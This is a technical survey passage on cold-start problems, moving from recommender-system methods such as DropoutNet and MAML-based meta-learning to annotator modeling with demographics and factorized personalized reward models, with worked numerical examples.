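For a new item, content is often the only information available. *General Item Representation Learning for Cold-start Content Recommendations* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) learns a vector for each user in the usual way but computes each item's vector with a neural network, from a video's frames or an article's text. The score is still the product of the two vectors. The method is meant for services such as YouTube, which receives 500 hours of video a minute, and news sites, where an article may be stale before enough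 people have clicked on it. *MARec* (Monteil, Vaskovych and colleagues, 2024) reports that item features derived from language models improved its ranking scores for new items by 47% to 106%.

### Hiding known vectors during training

A model trained on familiar users and items tends to make little use of profiles and content, because the vectors it has learned for them already predict ratings well. *DropoutNet* (Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen, 2017) hides some of these vectors during training so that the model learns to use profiles and content instead.

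1. They train an ordinary matrix factorization model, which gives each user a vector U and each item a vector V.
2. They build two neural networks. One turns a user's vector and profile into a new user vector, and the other turns an item's vector and content into a new item vector.
3. They train the networks so that the product of the new vectors matches the original score, U·V.
4. In each batch of training data, they replace the vectors of a random share of users and items with zeros. For those, the networks must reproduce the original score from the profile or content alone.

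For a hidden user, the training loss is

( U·V − f_user(0, profile) · f_item(V, content) )²

The zeros prevent both networks from copying the vectors they receive and ignoring everything else, so one model serves both familiar and new users.

Once a new user has shown interest in a few items, Volkovs and colleagues use the average of those items' vectors as the user's vector until the next full retraining. If Dev watches the war epic and the courtroom drama, the average is (1, 0), which represents a taste for serious films and no preference about action. They also train the networks on such averages, because an average can differ from the vector from full training.

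On a collection of scientific articles saved by 5,551 people, hiding only a tenth of the item vectors improved recommendations of new articles by more than 60%. Recommendations of familiar articles barely got worse until more than 70% of the vectors were hidden. The method still works less well for new users. On data from the job site XING, a list of 100 recommendations contained 41% of the jobs that familiar users went on to look at, and 23% of those that new users looked at.

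### Learning a starting point that adapts quickly

Another approach is to make the model quick to correct, since it will be wrong about a new user at first. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known version, MAML. Meta-learning means training a model on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. In a recommender system, each user is one such problem. Each user's ratings form a support set, from which the model adapts, and a query set, which tests the adapted model.

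The inner loop starts from shared parameters θ and takes a small step to reduce the loss on user i's support set:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇L_support,i(θ)

The outer loop then changes the shared starting point to reduce the loss that remains on the query sets after adaptation:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L_query,i(θ′ᵢ)

α and β are step sizes. The second gradient is taken with respect to the original θ, although the loss comes from the adapted θ′ᵢ, so the computer has to differentiate through the inner step. This makes training expensive. For a new user, only the inner step is necessary.

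A one-parameter example shows how this differs from ordinary training. Let α be 0.25, and let user A's loss be θ² and user B's be 2(θ − 3)², so A's ideal value of θ is 0 and B's is 3.

| | Starting θ | Total loss before adapting | A and B after one step | Total loss after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 2 | 6 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| **MAML** | 0 | 18 | 0 and 3 | 0 |

B's loss is steeper, so B can reach its ideal value in one step from any starting point. The best starting point is therefore the one that suits A. But the MAML starting point is three times worse before adaptation, because the outer loop doesn't optimize accuracy at that stage. A pooled model can thus be the better choice for someone who has supplied no data yet.

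MeLU applies MAML to recommendation. Lee and colleagues divide the parameters into two parts. The first turns user profiles and film descriptions into vectors, and the second, made up of the later layers, combines those vectors into a rating. The inner loop adapts only the second part to each user and keeps the first fixed to make training more stable. The outer loop updates both.

The MeLU paper tested its model on MovieLens, a set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. For new users and familiar films, MeLU's predictions were off by 0.79 stars on average after one inner step, compared with 1.07 for each of two older models. Five steps were hardly better than one. On a sparser set of book ratings, which used a ten-point scale, MeLU's average error was 1.87, compared with 2.05 for the better of the older models. Part of the gain may come from having more information, since the older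 models used only profiles and item descriptions, while MeLU also used the new user's own ratings. It had between three and ninety ratings from each new user, so some of them had already rated many items.

Later work varies the starting point. According to *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022), a survey, MAMO tailors it to the user's profile and PAML to the user's preferences, while MPML keeps several starting points and uses whichever does best on the user's first ratings. All three methods need enough data. Zhang, Li and their co-authors warn that meta-learners easily overfit when ratings are sparse, fitting the training users closely but doing badly on others.

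### Asking the new user

A service can also ask newcomers to rate a few items. People will know popular films, but if nearly everyone likes them, the service learns little from the ratings. Lee and colleagues scored each film by multiplying the size of the change its ratings cause in MeLU's inner loop by the number of people who have rated it, so a film has to be both informative and reasonably well known to score highly.

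Lee and colleagues tried this on 84 people. One group saw the 20 most popular films and rated 10.9 of them on average. The other saw the 20 films with the highest scores under the new rule and rated only 5.3 on average. Each person then received 20 recommendations. The second group gave theirs an average of 4.29 stars and the first group 3.94, even though the model had only about half as many ratings from the second group. This is encouraging, but each person rated only three or four of their recommendations, and the researchers give no margin of error.

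*Neural Interactive Collaborative Filtering* (2020) points out that collecting first ratings from new users can mean showing them highly irrelevant items. Adaptive interviews for reward models involve the same trade-off between learning about a person and being useful to them.

### Is meta-learning worth the trouble?

By 2023 meta-learning had become the most popular research approach to cold start in recommendation. Buffelli, Strzalka and colleagues (2023) questioned whether it deserved this popularity in *Is Meta-Learning the Right Approach for the Cold-Start Problem in Recommender Systems?* They compared six meta-learners, including MeLU and MAMO, with DropoutNet, the widely used DeepFM model, and a simple baseline of their own. The baseline computes a user's vector from the user's profile, the few items the user has rated and the items to be ranked, without changing any parameters for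 that user.

A meta-learner receives a new user's first ratings at test time. In earlier comparisons, researchers fine-tuned the other models on those ratings, which was inconvenient. Buffelli and colleagues instead supplied the ratings as extra inputs, so every model had the same information.

The table gives each group's best score for new users. Scores for the first three datasets are nDCG, which is 1 when the top five recommendations are in perfect order. Scores for KuaiRec are AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The table leaves out MetaHIN, a meta-learner that uses data about related users and was compared separately.

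| Dataset | Known items: best meta-learner | Known items: best simpler model | New items: best meta-learner | New items: best simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DBook** (books) | **0.929** | 0.927 | 0.904 | **0.953** |
| **MovieLens** (films) | **0.922** | 0.900 | 0.939 | **0.990** |
| **Yelp** (reviews) | **0.940** | 0.887 | 0.832 | **0.840** |
| **KuaiRec** (videos) | 0.681 | **0.716** | **0.606** | 0.564 |

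For new users, meta-learners came first on three of the four datasets when the items were familiar, while simpler models came first on three of the four when the items were also new. A version of the baseline that also used related users beat MetaHIN in six of the eight comparisons involving new users. Buffelli and colleagues conclude that simpler models can match meta-learning. That seems right about the general level of performance, but the results don't show that simpler models are consistently better for new users. No single method was reliably good, either. On Yelp, MAMO had the highest score of all the methods on familiar items and the lowest on new ones.

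In a further test on Yelp, removing the new user's ratings from the baseline raised its score on known items from 0.887 to 0.905, while removing the profile instead lowered it to 0.816. On new items, removing the ratings lowered the score from 0.847 to 0.802. The ratings therefore added nothing to what the profile already provided on known items, so that part of the Yelp benchmark may be a poor measure of how well a method learns from a few ratings.

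They also object that a meta-learner has to compute adjusted parameters for each user, then either store them or recompute them at every visit, and that it becomes hard to process many users' requests together. This is a serious problem for a service with a billion users.

Some later designs avoid much of this overhead. *Online Item Cold-Start Recommendation with Popularity-Aware Meta-Learning* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts items into a few bands of popularity and treats each band, rather than each item, as a learning problem. The system stores one set of adjusted parameters per band and does no fine-tuning when it serves a recommendation. This helps with new items, but grouping people the same way would lose some personalization.

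### A comparison from 2026

*Bridging the Topological Divide* (Qiu, 2026) compares several of these families on three sets of Amazon purchases and reviews. Qiu hid all the interactions for a random tenth of the products, then ranked those products for each user. The table shows how many of the hidden products a user had interacted with ranked in that user's top 20, as a percentage. The last row is calculated from the number of products in each set.

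| Method | Books | Electronics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DualGCN** (Qiu's method) | 10.1 | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| **DeepMusic** (vector from content only) | 8.9 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| **DropoutNet** | 7.8 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| **MetaEmbedding** (meta-learning) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| **Matrix factorization** | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| **Picking 20 at random** | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.1 |

Plain matrix factorization does no better than chance, as expected, since the new items' vectors are arbitrary. All the methods that use the product's title and category do much better, and the oldest and simplest of them, DeepMusic from 2013, beats Qiu's own method on electronics. The meta-learner comes last among these methods, but it was at a disadvantage because it is designed for a few interactions per new item and here there were none. Qiu also ran the competing methods, and had less reason to tune them carefully than the new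 one. The experiment covers only new items, so it doesn't show which family is best for new users.

### From recommenders to reward models

The parts of a recommender system correspond to those of a personalized reward model as follows.

| Recommender system | Reward model |
|---|---|
| User | Rater |
| Item | A question together with one answer |
| Star rating | A choice between two answers to the same question |
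| User vector p | Rater weights: how much the rater values each feature |
| Item vector q | Reward features: several scores for the same answer |
| Item average b | The part of the score that is the same for every rater |
| New user | Unseen rater |
| New item | Any newly written answer |

Putting the recommender's formula into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( b_A − b_B + p·(q_A − q_B) )

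The overall average and the rater's general harshness cancel out because they add the same amount to both answers' scores. Suppose b_A − b_B is 0.4 and q_A − q_B is (1, −1), perhaps because A is more detailed and less friendly. A new rater with p = (0, 0) has a 60% chance of choosing A, while a rater with p = (−0.5, 0.5) has a 35% chance. If rater vectors average to zero, setting p to zero amounts to using a pooled reward model, which is equivalent to recommending popular items. Factorized reward models have essentially this form, and Meta Reward Modeling applies the MAML idea to the rater's weights.

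The analogy between recommender systems and reward models fails first for items. A film stays in the catalogue for years and collects thousands of ratings, while an assistant writes a new answer every time. *A Meta-Learning Perspective on Cold-Start* notes that matrix factorization works extremely well where many users rate the same items and struggles where new ones, such as tweets, keep arriving. A table of learned item vectors would be useless to a reward model, so it has to compute q from the text of the question and answer, as Kim and colleagues do for news and video. Recommender systems use such content-based methods as a remedy for new items, but a reward model always needs them. Language models are well suited to computing q for any text, but the result may be poor for a kind of question that was absent from training.

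Preference data also have much less overlap between people. In the film example, Ana and Ben rated the same courtroom drama differently, which shows directly that their tastes differ. Community Alignment has overlapping judgments too, but in TL;DR and PRISM, two raters seldom judge the same pair. If one rater picks a long answer about tax and another picks a short answer about grief, they may have different tastes or may only have faced different questions. The model can tell these apart only if its features mean the same thing across both texts. Some recommender methods depend on overlap. One version of Buffelli and colleagues' baseline links users who gave the same rating to at least three of the same items, so it would link almost nobody in PRISM.

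The number of people matters too, particularly for meta-learning, which treats each person as one training example for the outer loop. MovieLens has thousands of users. The usual split of TL;DR has twenty seen raters, so a meta-learner would have only twenty examples from which to learn how to adapt, however many choices each rater made. PRISM has many more raters than TL;DR but very few choices from each.

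Informative ratings are easier to collect for reward models than for film recommenders. Lee and colleagues' participants could rate only films they had already seen, and they had seen about a quarter of the films chosen for being informative. Anyone can read two short answers on the spot and choose between them, so a developer can show every new rater the same informative pairs. This would also create the overlap between raters that ordinary preference data lack.

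## Predicting raters from their demographics or self-descriptions

A new rater who hasn't made any choices may still have filled in a form. Recommender systems use such forms to give new users a starting vector, and a personalized reward model could use them to set a new rater's starting weights. How much this helps depends on how closely people's judgments follow their age, education or stated values. Researchers have rarely tested this on choices between two AI answers. Most of the evidence comes from labeling tasks, in which a model predicts each annotator's label for a single text, such as a rating of how offensive a comment is.

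### Known and new annotators on five tasks

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 labels to 21,632 texts and reported their age, gender, race and education.

| Task | What annotators judged | Annotators | Labels from each (approx.) | New annotators in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
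| **Intimacy** | Tweets | 261 | 48 | 53 |
| **Offensiveness** | Reddit comments | 262 | 50 | 53 |
| **Politeness** | Emails | 506 | 50 | 102 |
| **Safety** | Conversations with a chatbot | 104 | 350 | 25 |
| **Sentiment** | Tweets | 1,481 | 41 | 297 |

The researchers took Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, added an output layer like those in reward models, and trained it to predict the label a particular person gave to a text. One version received only the text. A second also received a line describing the annotator, such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". A third received the text and an anonymous ID number for the annotator, and a fourth received the text, the description and the ID number. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and scored it with macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts rare labels as heavily as common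 ones.

They also split the data in two ways. When they split it by text, the test texts were new, but the model had seen other labels by the same people. When they split it by annotator, the model had a cold start with each person in the test set because it had trained on none of their labels, though it could have seen the texts.

When the data was split by text, the four attributes improved predictions a little on all five tasks. The ID improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference. When the data was split by annotator, the attributes had a negligible effect on every task. The IDs didn't help either, as expected, because the model had never seen them.

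The researchers also tried persona prompting, which means telling a language model to answer as a person with certain attributes, without training the model further. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding the attributes mostly made no difference or lowered scores slightly, though it raised them by about three points on politeness. With a 70-billion-parameter version, scores rose slightly on three tasks and fell on two.

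The results for new annotators are consistent across five quite different tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the safety test had only 25 new people, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed. All the annotators were from the United States, so the study can't show whether a rater's country is more informative than the other attributes.

### Rare profiles as name tags

If the model had learned how age or education affects judgments, the benefit should have carried over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that it was instead using the attributes to identify individual annotators. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less. His profile identifies him, and it is paired with dozens of his labels during training, so the model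 can learn his habits from them.

To check this, they returned to the split by text and compared annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had the most common combinations. Including the attributes produced the largest gains for people with unique combinations and no consistent gain for people with common ones. A model that had learned about groups should have done well on the common combinations, because it had labels from the most people with those attributes.

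The researchers mention another possible explanation in an appendix. People with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly, which would make the profile itself informative. The two explanations have much the same consequence for a cold start, because a model can't learn what a rare profile implies until someone who has it supplies some labels.

Splitting the data by person, as Geva and colleagues recommend, keeps a profile from working as a name tag in the test.

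### What an annotator's ID is worth

A rater's ID is useful because it links that person's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) used these links to train a separate output layer for each rater on top of a shared language model. This matched or beat standard models on seven subjective tasks.

Separate output layers work badly for annotators who have supplied few labels. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, instead used one shared output layer and gave each annotator an embedding, a learned vector like those in recommender systems. On tweets that 819 crowd workers had labeled for offensiveness, the average F1 per annotator was 69.7 out of 100 with embeddings, 66.8 with a model that ignored who the annotators were, and 61.9 with separate layers.

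However, embeddings don't help predict a new annotator's labels. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested them on both known and new annotators. On a sentiment task, embeddings raised a small model's accuracy for known annotators from 47.1% to 64.6%. For new annotators, accuracy was 43.9% with the text alone and between 37.0% and 40.8% with the different embeddings. On four other datasets with many annotators, embeddings lowered accuracy for new annotators by up to 1.5 points and never produced a real gain. Training never adjusts a new annotator's vector, just as it never adjusts Dev's in the film example.

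In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) tested how many labels a model needs from a known annotator. They used about 3,000 artificial subsets of seven datasets, varying the number of annotators and the number of labels from each. The improvement over a text-only model had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of labels per annotator. In subsets with at most 18 annotators, its correlation was only 0.16 with the number of annotators and 0.18 with the size of the dataset. On most datasets the improvement leveled off after a couple of hundred labels per person. The same people appeared in training and testing, so these figures don't measure performance on new raters, but they do show that five or ten choices from a new rater are far below the point where more data stops helping.

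### Why group differences predict individuals poorly

Many studies have found that different groups of annotators give different judgments on average. Using such averages to draw conclusions about individuals is called the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist William Robinson described in 1950. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models of annotators.

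Suppose two equally large groups rate how offensive a comment is on a scale from 0 to 100. Group A's average is 55 and group B's is 45, and within each group the ratings have a standard deviation of 20. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference would be eleven times its standard error, so it would clearly not be due to chance. It would still be a poor guide to any one person:

- **Prediction error.** A model that predicts 50 for everyone has a typical error of √(20² + 5²) ≈ 20.6 points. A model that predicts each person's group average has a typical error of 20. Knowing the group reduces the error by only 3%.
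- **Variance explained.** Group membership accounts for 5² / (20² + 5²), or about 6%, of the variation between people.
- **Overlap.** If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of group B will find the comment more offensive than a random member of group A 36% of the time.

A reward model predicts choices rather than ratings, and for choices, as in the guessing game, knowing a rater's group may not improve accuracy at all. If 65% of group A and 55% of group B prefer the more cautious of two answers, the best prediction for everyone is the cautious answer, with or without knowing the group. If instead 55% of group A and 45% of group B prefer it, knowing the group raises accuracy from 50% to 55%.

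In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues used labels from 5,002 annotators who had judged whether comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan were toxic. They started with the design that has a separate output layer for each annotator. In separate versions, they added a layer shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators between the groups, keeping the groups' relative sizes. For women, the model scored 62.2 without the shared layer, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The differences were not statistically significant for any group on any of the four attributes.

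Every annotator in this experiment's test already had a layer trained on their own labels, so the experiment shows only that group information adds little to those labels. A group average might still help predict annotators who have no labels, which the 2025 study tested by splitting its data by annotator.

A trait can be a statistically significant predictor of ratings but barely useful. *PluriHarms* (2026) tested whether 13 annotator traits, including demographics and psychological measures such as value orientations, predicted how harmful people rated various prompts. Ten of the traits were significant predictors, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variance. This is partly because most of the variation was between prompts, and a rater's traits can't explain why one prompt is more harmful than another. The traits would explain a larger share of the differences between people.

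### Studies in which demographics did help

Several studies have reached more favorable conclusions. Their implications for a new rater depend on whether the researchers tested on people who were absent from training and whether they compared the profile with the annotator's identity.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer of a moderation system decide openly whose judgment counts. The designer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system then picks matching annotators from its dataset, predicts how each would label a comment and combines the predictions. When content moderators composed their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of items.

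Gordon and colleagues used the full dataset from which the 2023 experiment took its sample, with 17,280 annotators and ratings from 0 to 4. A model that saw only the comment was wrong by 0.90 on average. Adding seven attributes, including race, age and political affiliation, reduced the error to 0.81, and then adding the annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61. Identity therefore reduced the error about twice as much as the attributes did, even though the attributes were added first. Identity was not tested on its own. The test comments were new, but the system was built to model annotators in its training data. That suits a jury of known people, but it also means that the seven attributes together could identify individual annotators. The comment-only model was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on combined labels rather than individual ones.

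*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used the same dataset and compared profiles with IDs. In its survey, raters reported what they read online, whether they had seen or been targeted by toxic content, and whether they considered it a problem.

| Information given to the model | Average error (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| **Text only** | 0.88 |
| **Text and ID** | 0.92 |
| **Text and demographics** | 0.79 |
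| **Text and survey answers** | 0.79 |
| **Text, demographics and survey answers** | 0.69 |
| **All of the above** | 0.74 |

The profile helped and the ID made predictions worse, but this may not contradict the later finding, because the full profile could also identify almost any rater whose labels were in the training data. The dataset contained no IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person.

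IDs may have done poorly because of the type of model. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes better use of descriptions than of arbitrary codes. Deng and colleagues had a similar problem with small models of the same generation. Putting an ID next to the text lowered accuracy on their sentiment task from 47.1% to 39.2%, while learned embeddings raised it. The much larger Llama 3 used written IDs without difficulty.

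In the most recent challenge, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that the 2023 experiment found nothing because it used one attribute at a time and relied on separate output layers with too little data. Their model combines seven or eight attributes and learns similar vectors for annotators who agree. Its F1 was 72.5 on hate speech and 64.5 on toxic comments, compared with 60.8 and 54.3 for the separate-layer design, which received no attributes.

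Both criticisms of the earlier experiment are reasonable, and Mokhberian and colleagues' results support the second. But the 2025 study also combined attributes and used a shared model, and it still found no benefit for new people. Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text, and they report that all but one of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test were also in the training data, as were about two-thirds of those in the toxicity test. Their gains could therefore come from recognizing individual annotators. Separate scores for the remaining third of the toxicity annotators would be much better evidence about new people.

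Demographics are most likely to matter when the content concerns the rater's own group. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite research in which LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other people did, and they expected group layers to help more on such content than on their own broad mix of comments. Fleisig and colleagues built a system that predicts which group a comment targets and then how members of that group will rate it. It predicted the members' combined ratings 22% better than their baseline, which is useful for deciding whose opinion to seek about a comment. To show that the system also helps with a cold start, researchers would have to predict labels by new members of the group and compare the errors with a text-only model's.

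### Political opinions, attitudes and stated values

Demographics can predict new people when opinion on the subject divides along demographic lines. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained models on half of the raters in each of six datasets and tested them on the other half. They measured the usefulness of a profile by how much it reduced the average loss on new raters:

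usable information = loss without the profile − loss with the profile

A full demographic profile reduced the loss only slightly on hate speech and chatbot safety, and the reduction was not statistically significant. It reduced the loss considerably on OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions put to Americans, because political affiliation strongly predicted the answers. A reward model may therefore benefit from knowing a new rater's politics when the question is political, but there is little reason to expect the same benefit on non-political questions, such as one about a spreadsheet.

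On the safety data, sorting raters into two types by their past ratings captured 60% of the information that their examples provided. The types differed mainly in how easily people took offense. When Sorensen and colleagues used four types, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. People differed in a consistent way that also applied to new raters, but asking about age, gender and race couldn't reveal it.

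This suggests asking about the relevant attitude directly. In Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, a few questions about online experiences and opinions were as useful as the demographic profile, and less intrusive. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about labels for sexism in 2024. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics, although that experiment used only 600 training examples. Both results concern abusive language, where the attitude is close to the judgment. Someone who says that toxic content is a serious problem has revealed something about how they will label it. It is less obvious what to ask to find out whether a person likes short answers or long ones.

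There is less evidence about values that people describe in their own words. Sorensen and colleagues found that written value profiles were more informative than demographics on every dataset that had both, except OpinionQA. But a language model wrote those profiles from each rater's past ratings, so this method doesn't work for someone who hasn't rated anything yet. The researchers suggest that surveys or interviews could provide profiles instead. PRISM includes self-descriptions, but the researchers' results on that dataset are noisy. *PRISM-X* later tested demographic prompting by having people judge the assistant's answers.

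*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports one of the few other results on choices rather than labels. A pool of 550 raters read scenarios and picked the better of two actions, one of which expressed a particular trait. Raters favored that action at similar rates across all recorded demographic groups. These rates are averages, so individuals within each group may still have differed widely, but their demographics would have helped little in predicting those differences.

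## Reward models with shared features and personal weights

A new rater's choices are a better guide to their taste than a profile, but few people would make the thousands of choices needed to train a reward model of their own. Factorized reward models can manage with far fewer because they learn the reward features from many raters' choices, and only how much each feature counts from the individual's:

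r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here r_h(x, y) is rater h's score for answer y to question x, φ(x, y) is the list of reward features, and w_h is the list of rater h's weights. The dot is the same sum of products as in the film example. This is matrix factorization with item vectors computed from text, except that the recommender's separate term for what everybody likes becomes another feature, which all raters weight similarly.

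Barreto and colleagues built φ from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model from Google, by replacing its final layer with one that outputs, for instance, 32 numbers. All raters share the model's two billion parameters, and only the 32 weights are personal. Bose and colleagues point out that because the reward is a weighted sum, a developer who has a finished reward model can use existing methods to train one language model per feature and combine them for any set of weights, instead of training one per person.

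### Fitting a new rater

When a new rater arrives, the features stay fixed and only the rater's weights, w_h, are fitted. Each of the rater's choices provides a list of known numbers, Δ = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), and a yes-or-no outcome, whether A won. The probability that A wins is sigmoid(w_h · Δ), so finding the weights that best predict the outcomes is ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the best one, and with so few weights the computation is quick.

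Suppose a reward model has two features, which happen to measure detail and friendliness. Answer A scores one point higher than B on detail and one point lower on friendliness, so Δ = (+1, −1). The rater's starting weights are (0.8, 0.4). The score difference is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which gives A a 60% chance of being preferred.

The rater picks B. The gradient of the loss is the predicted probability minus the outcome (0, because A lost), multiplied by Δ. One step of size 1 gives

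w ← (0.8, 0.4) − 0.6 × (1, −1) = (0.2, 1.0)

The score difference is now 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, and A's chance has fallen to 31%.

The step also changes predictions about other questions. If an answer is one point more detailed than its rival and equally friendly, its chance of being preferred falls from 69% to 55%. But an answer that is one point ahead on both features still has a 77% chance, because the two weights still add up to 1.2. As with Dev's rating of the war epic, one observation determines only one combination of the weights.

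If the algorithm kept taking steps on this single choice, the weights would grow forever, since the loss keeps falling as B's predicted chance approaches 100%. The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes large weights. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the best fit is (−0.34, 0.34), which gives A a 34% chance. However, this penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where every pair gets 50%, a poor guess for a stranger when most people agree on many pairs. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving a rater with no choices the average of the known raters' weights. It would also be sensible for the penalty to pull weights towards that average instead of zero.

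### Training features and weights together

During training, neither the features nor the weights are known. For each recorded choice, the algorithm adjusts the rater's weights as above. It also adjusts the network so that the two answers' features move further apart in the direction the rater's weights favor. If a rater's weight on a feature is zero, that rater's choices don't change the feature.

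Training the shared features and personal weights together is not a convex problem. With a single feature, a weight of 2 and a feature difference of 3 give a score difference of 6, and so do −2 and −3. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are zero, so the model scores both responses equally. Because many equally good solutions have worse ones between them, the result can depend on the arbitrary values that training starts from.

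Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found this a serious problem for their version, PReF, and addressed it in two steps. They first arrange the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers, and use singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to find the few patterns that best reproduce it. If half the raters choose A, A, B, B on four pairs and the other half choose B, B, A, A, one pattern explains the whole table, with a positive weight for the first group and a negative weight for the second. Starting from these patterns, they then train features and weights on the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on large rater weights. When they left out either step and trained ten models, the results varied more between runs. For new raters, the variation was much greater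 without the decomposition.

The decomposition needs several raters to judge the same pair. Because most datasets lack that overlap, Shenfeld and colleagues ran many of their experiments on choices made by language models acting as raters, and called for a large dataset of overlapping human judgments.

Even a perfectly trained model doesn't have a unique set of features. It could use the sum and difference of detail and friendliness in place of the two original features. The answers in the example would then differ by (0, 2), and converting the weights to (0.6, 0.2) would keep the score difference at 0.4. Shenfeld and colleagues note that changing the weights can compensate in this way for any invertible mixing of the features. A weight therefore doesn't directly measure how much a person values a particular quality, and two models trained on the same data may divide people's tastes up differently.

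This freedom affects how much each choice changes the predictions for a new rater. Doubling both features in the example and halving both weights leaves every prediction the same. But Δ is now (2, −2), so after the same choice and with the same step size of 1, A's chance falls from 60% to 1% instead of 31%. PReF's penalty limits this problem by keeping the rater weights, and so the features, on a reasonable scale.

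The designer must also choose how many features to use. More features can capture finer differences in taste but require more choices from each new rater. With forty choices per new rater, PReF gained little beyond six features. The number of training raters also limits the number of useful features. The weights of m raters can vary in at most m independent directions, so TL;DR's twenty seen raters can support at most twenty useful features. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too much capacity may turn into a set of separate reward models, one per training rater, with no shared features to apply to a new rater.

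### Six versions of the idea

PReF, Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model, and Bose and colleagues' LoRe appeared independently at about the same time and use almost the same formula. PAL instead represents people by ideal points. Two other methods obtain the weights differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents variational reward factorization (VRF), which accounts for uncertainty about the rater. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse mixture of experts that lets the weights vary with the question.

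| Method | The personal part | Fitting a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-feature model** | Any weights, positive or negative | Logistic regression |
| **LoRe** | Weights of zero or more that add up to 1 | Logistic regression within those limits |
| **PReF** | Any weights, with a penalty on large ones | Logistic regression with the penalty |
| **PAL** | A blend of prototype raters | Gradient steps on the blend |
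| **VRF** | A probability distribution that determines the weights | One pass through an encoder network |
| **Sparse mixture of experts** | Weights that depend on the question | An update to the network that sets the weights |

**LoRe.** Limiting the weights keeps them from growing without bound, but it also restricts the preferences they can represent. In the example, the lowest chance LoRe could give answer A is 27%, with weights of (0, 1). It would reach 27% after the rater's first choice, because without a penalty the best fit puts all the weight on friendliness. LoRe also can't use a negative weight to represent dislike. To cover both people who like long answers and people who hate them, it has to learn one feature that rewards length and another that rewards brevity.

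LoRe averages the training loss within each rater before summing across raters, so the most prolific raters don't dominate the features. Bose and colleagues trained only one layer on top of a frozen reward model, which takes little compute but limits the features to what that reward model already represents.

**PAL.** Psychologists have used ideal points since 1950. Each answer and each rater has a position in the same space, and a rater prefers the nearer answer. If a person's ideal length is 100 words, a 50-word answer beats a 200-word one, and a plain weight on length could not express that preference for the middle. The difference from a weighted sum is smaller than it looks, though. With f for an answer's position and a for the rater's,

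−|f − a|² = −|f|² + 2a·f − |a|²

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. This leaves a weighted sum, 2a·f, plus a term that is the same for every rater. A reward-feature model can learn that extra term as another feature.

PAL builds each ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalize to people whose ideal point lies outside the region the prototypes enclose. A second version, PAL-B, lets each prototype's preferred direction change with the question. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their own formula.

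**VRF.** Lee and colleagues object that earlier methods fit each rater in isolation and treat the result as certain, regardless of how many choices it is based on. In VRF, an encoder network uses each choice to estimate the rater's position in a space of preferences, with a variance that indicates how reliable the estimate is. The model then combines these estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one choice suggests a position of 1 with variance 1, and another suggests 0 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 with variance 0.8. The rater's feature weights depend on how close this combined distribution is to each of several learned reference distributions, one per feature.

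Because working out a new rater's weights requires no gradient steps, it takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF. These times exclude the language model's processing of the examples.

VRF also makes its predictions less confident when the features disagree:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( μ / √(1 + πs²/8) )

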